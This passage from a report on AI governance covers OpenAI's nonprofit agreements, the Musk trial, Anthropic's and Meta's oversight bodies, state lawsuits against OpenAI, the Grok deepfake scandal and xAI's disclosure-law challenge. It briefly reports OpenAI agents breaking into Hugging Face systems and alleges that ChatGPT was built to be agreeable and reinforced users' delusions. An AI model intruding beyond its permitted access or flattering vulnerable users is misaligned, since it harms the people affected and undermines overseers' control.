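The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between the state's attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit. It applies only to those two parties, so a donor, employee or member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it has to persuade the attorney general to act. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract ends only if both sides agree in writing. Delaware's attorney general can also go to court over the commitments made to her office and the Foundation directors' duties under Delaware charity law.

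Some conditions would be easy to enforce because a judge could quickly see whether OpenAI had met them. The company must publish a report on its mission every year. Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who served only on its own board. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in the Class N rights. But the contract gives the attorney general no express veto over those changes, so an attorney general who objected would have to use the three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. The Foundation's board could also give up the Class N shares.

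The power to halt a release is more important and harder to enforce. The Foundation can hold the company to it by contract. If the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle pursue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission. But the state would have to prove what the directors were thinking, and a September 2024 document setting out the committee's authority is not public. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written reasons for each major safety decision, which would make such a case much easier to bring.

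In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. The company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use. However, Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. Without the attorneys general, enforcement would mostly fall to shareholders, because under Delaware law only they can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its stated benefit. Shareholders would rarely want to sue the company for putting profit ahead of that benefit.

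### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and claimed that it had broken a charitable trust by turning to profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that his gifts had no conditions attached, so he had no trust to enforce.

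Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the other questions if they found that a claim was filed too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

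The time limit for suing was three years. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a Microsoft investment removed the profit caps. Gradual change makes it hard for any such claimant to decide when to sue, because a lawsuit over the first small step may look premature, but waiting for the last step may exceed the time limit. The verdict doesn't stop the attorneys general from enforcing their own agreements, since they weren't parties to the case.

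The rest of the lawsuit continues. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* describes a second phase about competition law and OpenAI's counterclaims, with a mediator trying to settle everything. Musk has asked for a separate final judgment on the trust claims so that he can appeal immediately, but by the autumn of 2026 the court had not granted it and he had not appealed. His companies' separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas is set for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

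### The first year of the new structure

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and its safety committee. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board, about six weeks before the deadline for meeting that condition. The Foundation linked the appointment to the attorneys general's reviews.

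All of the Foundation's eleven directors except Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sit on the company's board. If these two wanted the Foundation to overrule the company, they would need the votes of at least four of the other nine. The state addresses this conflict of loyalties through annual training on directors' duties, some of which the company's compliance officer provides.

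*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, also objects to directors' outside investments. Documents from the Musk trial showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The review's claim that the California agreement requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly goes too far. The agreement entitles the Foundation to reasonable resources from the company but sets no minimum for the committee. The lack of a minimum is arguably a bigger problem than a broken promise would be. A few part-time directors can't closely supervise a company with thousands of employees.

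The committee didn't prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into systems at Hugging Face in summer 2026. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served the company with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena compels an answer, so the attorneys general don't have to rely on what OpenAI chooses to tell them at their regular meetings.

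### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and its share of the board was due to grow over time. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority.

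The trustees can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees don't run the company or approve its models, and this separation may help in a crisis because they aren't also responsible for payroll. But the directors are, and they would face the same threat of resignations that OpenAI's board faced.

Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know what majority is required. An investor with 20% of the votes, for example, could block an amendment alone if the threshold were 85%, but not if it were 75%. Yoshino and Lemos criticise this secrecy and the trustees' one-year terms. The trustees do choose their own successors, which at least keeps management from replacing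 them with friends.

Anthropic has never been a charity, so the law that gave Delaware and California power over OpenAI doesn't apply to it in the same way. According to Anthropic, the company can enforce the trust, and so can shareholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. If both wanted the trust not to use its powers, it is unclear who would go to court to enforce it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

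Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether particular posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond to the board's recommendations on wider policy, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, which Meta was free to decline. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

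Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record, but a company can more easily accept recommendations that require little of it, and the percentage gives equal weight to a clearer error message and a major policy change. In January 2025 Meta announced a broad loosening of its content rules, and months later the board criticised the company for acting hastily.

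Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to provide more when the money runs out, and the board's members presumably know this.

### A similar body for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. The companies would fund these bodies irrevocably. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Each body would judge its company against standards that the company couldn't change for convenience, such as international human rights law or a charter it had committed to in advance. Some decisions would be binding and others advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

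These provisions would fix several weaknesses of Anthropic's trust, particularly its secrecy and its trustees' short terms. But the Oversight Board's design may not transfer well to AI companies. The board learns of problems because users appeal when Meta removes a post or leaves one up. If a company uses an AI system only internally, there are no outside users to appeal, and the proposal doesn't list a right to inspect systems or documents. Meta can also restore a post it shouldn't have removed, but it couldn't recall an AI model once people had downloaded the weights.

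It is also unclear why a company would agree to a binding check. English kings accepted Parliament's control because it helped them borrow, and Meta set up its Oversight Board after a series of public crises. An AI developer might agree in order to win over customers or head off stricter laws, but it could later stop needing to do either.

The table puts the five questions to OpenAI's board as it was in 2023, and to the other two bodies as they are now.

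| Question | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it learn of the use? | Yes, but it accused Altman of a lack of candour | Probably, but its rights to information are not public | Yes, for posts that users or Meta refer to it |
| Had it authority over the actor? | Yes, full legal control | Yes, through a majority of directors | Over particular posts only |
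| Was it independent? | Half the directors worked there | Trustees have no stake, but shareholders can change the terms | Mostly, but Meta supplies the money |
| Could it stop or punish? | Legally yes, but its main decision lasted four days | Can replace directors, with no public test in a crisis | Can reverse Meta's decision on a post, but not fine it |
| Did it act in time? | It acted quickly but couldn't sustain the decision | No public test | Usually after the post has spread |

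### Whether such checks can hold under pressure

All three bodies depend on the company they are supposed to limit. Critics conclude that such a check works only in disputes where losing would do the company little harm. When the stakes are high enough, staff can leave, investors can withhold money, and the company's partners can protect their own interests. The Foundation is richer than the board of 2023 was, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that it is now the largest charity in the United States. But much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. At its stake's original value of $130 billion, halting a release would have cost the Foundation $13 billion if the share price had fallen by 10% as a result. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which gives it another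 reason to favour speed.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft has changed too. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, so Microsoft would have less power in a repeat of the 2023 board crisis. But OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, which it would struggle to pay for without releasing products.

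A weak internal check can still be useful to a stronger outside authority. OpenAI's board lost the confrontation in 2023, but the charity and its written mission survived. When OpenAI tried to end the charity's control a year later, two attorneys general had legal grounds to intervene, and they did so before the deal closed. If the founders had started an ordinary company in 2015, neither official could have demanded a safety committee with power over releases. Consumer and competition law would still have applied, but neither requires a company to put humanity ahead of its investors.

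This reply is convincing about 2025, but it proves less than its supporters might like. The attorneys general mostly preserved a power similar to the one that had already failed, and left it with directors who nearly all serve the company too. The attorneys general aren't entirely free of the company's influence either. The first condition in California's agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble has much about jobs and tax revenue. A state that wants a company to stay may hesitate to sue it. Still, attorneys general are less exposed to pressure from OpenAI's employees, who can't force them to resign by threatening to move to Microsoft.

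## Consumer and disclosure law applied to OpenAI and xAI

Delaware and California could set conditions for OpenAI because it began as a charity, which most AI developers did not. But nearly all developers advertise and sell something, and every US state has a law against deceptive business practices. Legislators passed most of these laws in the 1960s and 1970s with used cars and door-to-door salesmen in mind, but the laws also cover chatbots because companies sell chatbots and make claims about them.

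### What an attorney general has to prove

A state attorney general can demand a company's documents and sue it on behalf of the public. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, while its own tests show that the chatbot often encourages them to harm themselves. If a teenager dies, the parents can sue, but they have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, and the company will blame the child's illness or troubles at school. An attorney general who sues for deception generally has to prove only that the advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important.

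If the state wins, a court can order the company to stop the unlawful conduct, repay customers and pay penalties. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so misleading 50,000 parents could in theory cost $500 million. However, judges have wide discretion in counting violations.

Many of these laws also ban *unfair* practices, so a state can challenge the product itself as well as its advertising. Unfairness is harder to prove because the state typically has to show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. States can also claim *public nuisance*, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a community's health or safety. It is unclear how far this doctrine applies to ordinary products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it found that the doctrine didn't cover the company's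 sale of opioids.

The Constitution also limits what attorneys general can demand. In April 2026 the Supreme Court sided unanimously with a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres that objected to a New Jersey subpoena for donor information (Baranauckas, 2026, *Justices Rule NJ Info Demand Chilled Anti-Abortion Speech*). An AI developer would struggle to protect its safety tests on the same grounds, because the tests don't reveal anybody's political associations.

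### The suits against OpenAI

Bereaved families were the first to sue. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits filed in California in November 2025, whose claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert an emergency contact. The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman then sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) summarises another case, in which a Canadian mother alleges that her 24-year-old daughter told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and that OpenAI's safety systems never passed the exchanges to a human reviewer.

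In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, xAI, Google and other companies, demanding better testing and safeguards. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to go to court when it filed a civil suit.

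The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) combines claims of deception, unfairness and public nuisance. It mainly alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and told everybody it was reliable, while knowing it was neither. The state says OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the product.

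Uthmeier expressly disclaimed any federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. He also sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that Altman decided which features went into ChatGPT. Suing him personally is one way to address what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because a chief executive who might have to pay a penalty can't treat it as the company's expense.

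On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that it therefore reinforces delusions, gives harmful medical advice and helps people plan violence. They want penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and the profits OpenAI made from young people it harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some of the states also want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors.

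OpenAI told the states that it has "industry-leading, age-specific protections", that no system is perfect, and that it wants to work with them on rules for the whole industry. It had earlier denied responsibility for the Florida shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. That is a reasonable defence to a claim that ChatGPT caused a crime, but a weaker one to a claim about advertising, because a company can sell a useful product and still mislead people about its dangers.

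No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true. Geo News counts dozens of private suits as well.

### How far consumer law can reach

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI before the trial. Private plaintiffs normally have to show that without such an order they would suffer harm that money can't repair. Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing this law needs to show only a substantial likelihood of winning (WPTV, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, 2026).

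He asked the court to keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida, make OpenAI warn users of the risks at every login, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language. He also asked it to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. The eight other states want something similar for models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

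The demands about new models stretch consumer law a long way. A false advertisement in Florida gives a judge good reason to stop the advertisement, and perhaps sales to children there, but much weaker reason to control research in California on a model that nobody has advertised. Florida's lawyers rely partly on Altman's statement to the UN Security Council five days earlier that companies shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. But even if the judge agreed, a state court in rural Highlands County with no technical staff would have to decide which safeguards were good enough.

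OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It had announced the pause three days before Florida filed the motion. According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026), the judge had not yet ruled on the injunction.

### What OpenAI changed before any judgment

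The suits have probably already changed ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later. It has also added reminders to take a break and default restrictions for users under 18. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, a newspaper reported that OpenAI had flagged the suspect's account months earlier without telling the police. The company then agreed to new policies on working with Canadian law enforcement, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

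OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, since the deaths were also bad publicity. It is unclear how much protection the changes give. Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't verify anyone's age and that parents can't monitor their children's conversations. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, only half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when it reminds them to.

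A pending lawsuit can therefore interrupt a harmful practice sooner than a verdict could, as also happened with Robodebt. But the company chooses which changes to make, and it can reverse them if the case is dropped or dismissed.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of his social network X, where users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could see what was happening without a subpoena.

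The research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that over half the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days.

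Regulators reacted within days of the first big news reports. By 5 January, French ministers had complained to prosecutors, India's government was demanding explanations, and a European Commission spokesman had called the images illegal. X dismissed the press reports as lies, and Musk responded to public figures' concerns with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Mann (2026), *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and they restored access within a few weeks.

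X first restricted Grok on 9 January, limiting image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had introduced measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people into explicit images. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open. It also mentions a separate investigation by Britain's data protection regulator.

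A substantial restriction came about three weeks after the start of AI Forensics' sample and only ten days after Ofcom's first contact. That is much faster than the five years of Robodebt, but at the estimated rate Grok would have made another 20,000 images of children in those ten days. The restriction may also not have been fully effective. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes further restrictions on Grok in October and reports that it had still made sexualised images when prompted. If "effective change" means that Grok reliably refuses such requests, it took at least nine months.

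### Investigations without penalties

Punishment has been much slower. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site. But it has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before making a final decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October.

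The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* notes that the Commission has fined only two companies under this law. One was X, which received a €120 million fine in December 2025 for matters unrelated to these images.

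In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was legally part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. A risk report is of little use to a regulator if the company writing it can leave out its own riskiest product. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the Commission will enforce the Act at all, because hardly anyone disputes that sexualised images of children are illegal.

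The British law has a different gap. Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network, but Ofcom has warned that the law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The same model could therefore produce the same picture in a separate app with less risk that Ofcom would intervene.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than vigorously enforcing old ones. But violations of the ban should be easier to prove, because officials mainly have to show that a tool undresses people in images. To punish X under the Digital Services Act, they have to show that X assessed and managed its risks badly, which can take years to argue.

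Minnesota also banned such tools, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, claiming the ban violated its freedom of speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, primarily because xAI had waited almost three months after the state passed it. xAI has appealed. It is also suing Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, for breach of contract after she claimed that Grok had made explicit images of her. She denies signing any such contract, according to Brewer's *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit* (2026). Developers can also use the courts, both against states and against people who complain about their products.

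### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

xAI's most important case concerns a law with much milder demands. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level" summary of the data they used to train it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists its 12 topics, which include who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through California's general law on unfair competition.

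Supporters compare the summaries to ingredient labels. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the public learned of child abuse images in a widely used training dataset only because outside researchers could inspect it. But AB 2013 wouldn't give researchers that kind of access. OpenAI's summary names only broad groups such as public material, data from partners and data from users, so an illustrator couldn't find out from it whether OpenAI had used a particular drawing.

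xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, with three constitutional arguments:

- **Speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California is forcing it to talk about how it builds Grok, and that the state is doing so because it dislikes the company's views.
- **Property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without compensation, and a trade secret can be property. If xAI had found an unusually good source of engineering data, for example, naming the source would tell competitors where to look. The argument is stronger for older systems, because their developers chose the data before California required any disclosure.
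- **Vagueness.** A law must tell people what they have to do. xAI argues that this one is unconstitutionally vague, and the statute indeed doesn't define how much detail a "high-level" summary needs.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. xAI had to show that it would probably win, and Bernal criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't identified what was distinctive about its own. Mondaq's legal commentary adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder to believe that compliance would destroy a business.

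The ruling was only a partial success for California. Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He was most sympathetic to the speech argument.

### Three levels of review

Whether the speech argument succeeds depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three standards a court might use. The two less strict standards apply only to commercial speech, roughly speech connected with selling something.

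| Standard | What the state must show | Usual result for a disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| Relaxed review (*Zauderer*) | Factual, uncontroversial information, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome to provide | Most laws survive |

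The standard of review affects how easily California could defend the duty to state roughly how large a dataset is. Under relaxed review, it would probably be enough for California to argue that the size is a fact and helps customers compare products. Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI could ask why customers need the size if they can already see how well the model performs. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to show that the duty was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and helping people choose a chatbot may not count as one.

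In an earlier case, the outcome changed with the standard of review. California had required social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A trial judge applied relaxed review and let the law stand. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny to the same reporting requirement and blocked it.

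Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013. He thought the law concerned commercial speech, since the summaries it requires would help people compare models on the market. But he didn't apply a more relaxed review, because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary.

xAI appealed, asking for strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want relaxed review. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published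 no decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply. The Supreme Court may change the standard anyway. In June it asked the federal government whether it should hear a challenge to Oregon's drug-price disclosure law, as Moreno (2026), in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, reports.

### Which disclosures are most at risk

A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes supporters of AB 2013 who think such a ruling is unlikely but would be very damaging.

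These laws may be more vulnerable than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts are more comfortable with laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product than with laws that require them to make judgments about it. The Ninth Circuit blocked a law that required online services to report on the risks they posed to children, partly because it made businesses "opine" on harm. The size of a dataset is a plain fact, but the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon is a contested judgment. A regulator trying to prevent a disaster would still learn far more from that judgment than from the size of the dataset. Legislators can reduce the problem by asking for facts about risk, such as which tests a company ran and their results, and leaving the conclusions to others.

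OpenAI could use xAI's arguments against the states. The warning that Florida wants at every login is compelled speech, and a ban on first-person language would control what a chatbot may say. The core of Florida's case is much less vulnerable to these arguments, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising.

That difference gives developers a reason to stay silent about safety. A developer that publishes nothing is much harder to sue for deception than one that publishes detailed safety claims, which attorneys general can test. Disclosure laws exist partly to remove this advantage. If courts strike them down but still punish false claims, careful lawyers will advise developers to say as little about safety as possible.

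## Older agencies governing AI in twenty jurisdictions

Florida and California can sue OpenAI and xAI fairly easily because both companies are American. Most governments have no leading AI developer at home to sue, license or tax, yet their citizens use the same models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and four co-authors, examines how twenty such jurisdictions respond, based on the rules in force or under discussion at the end of July 2026.

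### How the study counts rules

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. No company based in any of them had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere build general-purpose models, but train them with fewer operations than that.

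The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas, and found a different weakness in each.

| Area | What a rule in this area does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Makes somebody look for large-scale dangers | Fewer than a quarter of the rules require sharing the result with a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Makes somebody test a model or check claims about it | 90 of 136 rules provide for self-assessment |
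| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans a use, ability or outcome, or makes somebody watch for breaches | 56% of 127 prohibitions don't say who would notice a breach |
| Serious incident reporting | Makes somebody report a grave harm | 19 of 27 rules state no consequence for staying silent |

The researchers found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, guidelines, national strategies and bills. For each relevant section, they recorded who has to act, how strong the wording is and whether the document is legally binding. An AI model proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

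The data contain 382 rules and 205 confirmed absences. An absence counts as confirmed if a full search found no rule in one of the four areas and an outside expert knew of none. Most trackers of AI policy list only the rules that exist, so a country without a rule looks the same as a country nobody has examined. South Africa has no rule in any of the four areas, because its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026.

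### Few binding rules and few new regulators

Nineteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one rule, and eleven have rules in all four areas. But only 85 of the 382 rules, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding rules of their own, though EU law applies in two of them, France and Germany.

Schwab and colleagues also counted the institutions responsible for these rules. Of 144 bodies, 113 existed before they had any role in AI. Governments have since given 84 of these a formal AI mandate, while the other 29 deal with AI through their existing functions. Only nine of the 144 are dedicated AI regulators.

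The older bodies also have most of the enforcement powers. About 69 of the 144 bodies can enforce rules, and all but four of those are older. That is roughly 58% of the older bodies (65 of 113), compared with 13% of the bodies that governments created for AI (four of 31). One of those four exists only in a Kenyan bill that parliament hasn't passed.

Eleven jurisdictions have set up an institute or office to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. If it found that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, it could warn the developer and ministers but couldn't order the developer to delay the release.

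### Why the duties fall on deployers

An older agency can most easily give orders to the organisations it already supervises. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued AI guidance to the financial institutions it licenses. The guidance includes an annual cybersecurity review of their outside AI suppliers. If a bank in Abu Dhabi runs its customer service on an American model, the central bank can question the bank and ultimately threaten its licence, but it has no such power over the developer. The bank can try to write some of the central bank's demands into its contract with the developer, though a developer with millions of customers may refuse.

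Other agencies have extended their authority to AI in the same way. India regulates online platforms, Brazil's judicial council regulates AI in the country's courts, and Japan's government sets conditions for companies that want to sell it AI. This approach is fast because it needs no new regulator and often no new statute. None of the five financial documents in the study is a statute, but 15 of their 21 rules come from a supervisor that can enforce them.

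Much of the guidance addresses developers. The rules on evaluation address them almost as often as deployers, 40 times against 43. But only six of the 136 evaluation rules are in binding law, and only two of those require a developer to have its model evaluated, one in the EU's AI Act and one in a 2025 South Korean law. Outside the EU, no developer is legally required to report a serious incident.

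Older reporting duties also cover only the kinds of harm their drafters had in mind. Suppose five banks use the same model to screen loan applications, and it wrongly rejects thousands of people. The banks may not have to report anything, because no data has leaked, no service has failed and no transaction looks suspicious. Even if each bank reported its own errors, the reports might not reveal that the errors had the same cause. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining such reports across models and companies.

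Agencies can partly fix this by explicitly adding AI to the old duty. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has told financial firms to file a report through the existing channel when they suspect that somebody has used generative AI or a deepfake for fraud.

### What the count leaves out

The study describes what rules require and acknowledges that it didn't observe whether anyone obeys them. In Japan, which has no binding rule in the data, an expert consulted for the study said companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, industry at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as AI. But a binding law can have little effect if the agency responsible for it has no technical staff, and the study didn't measure staff or budgets. The 22% figure could therefore understate or overstate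 how much these governments influence behaviour.

The totals also depend on how the researchers counted. They made one entry per section, so a long guideline can add more to the totals than a short statute with heavy penalties. They chose the sample deliberately, so it doesn't represent the world. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU has the most complete coverage.

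The study covers only documents that define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it, so it excludes general laws that never mention such AI, however much power they give regulators. One such law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, which the Italian data protection authority used against ChatGPT in 2023.

### Italy's emergency order

The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. The organisation must also tell people what it does with their data and keep the data accurate. Each EU country has an independent authority to enforce these rules, and Italy's is called the Garante.

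On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial credit card details. The Garante read about the bug in the press and began an investigation that soon widened to other issues. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and hadn't told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people and had no age check, although the service was meant for people over 13.

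On 30 March the Garante's president used an emergency power to restrict OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The block stopped the company from collecting new conversations from them but couldn't remove what the model had already learned from data about Italians.

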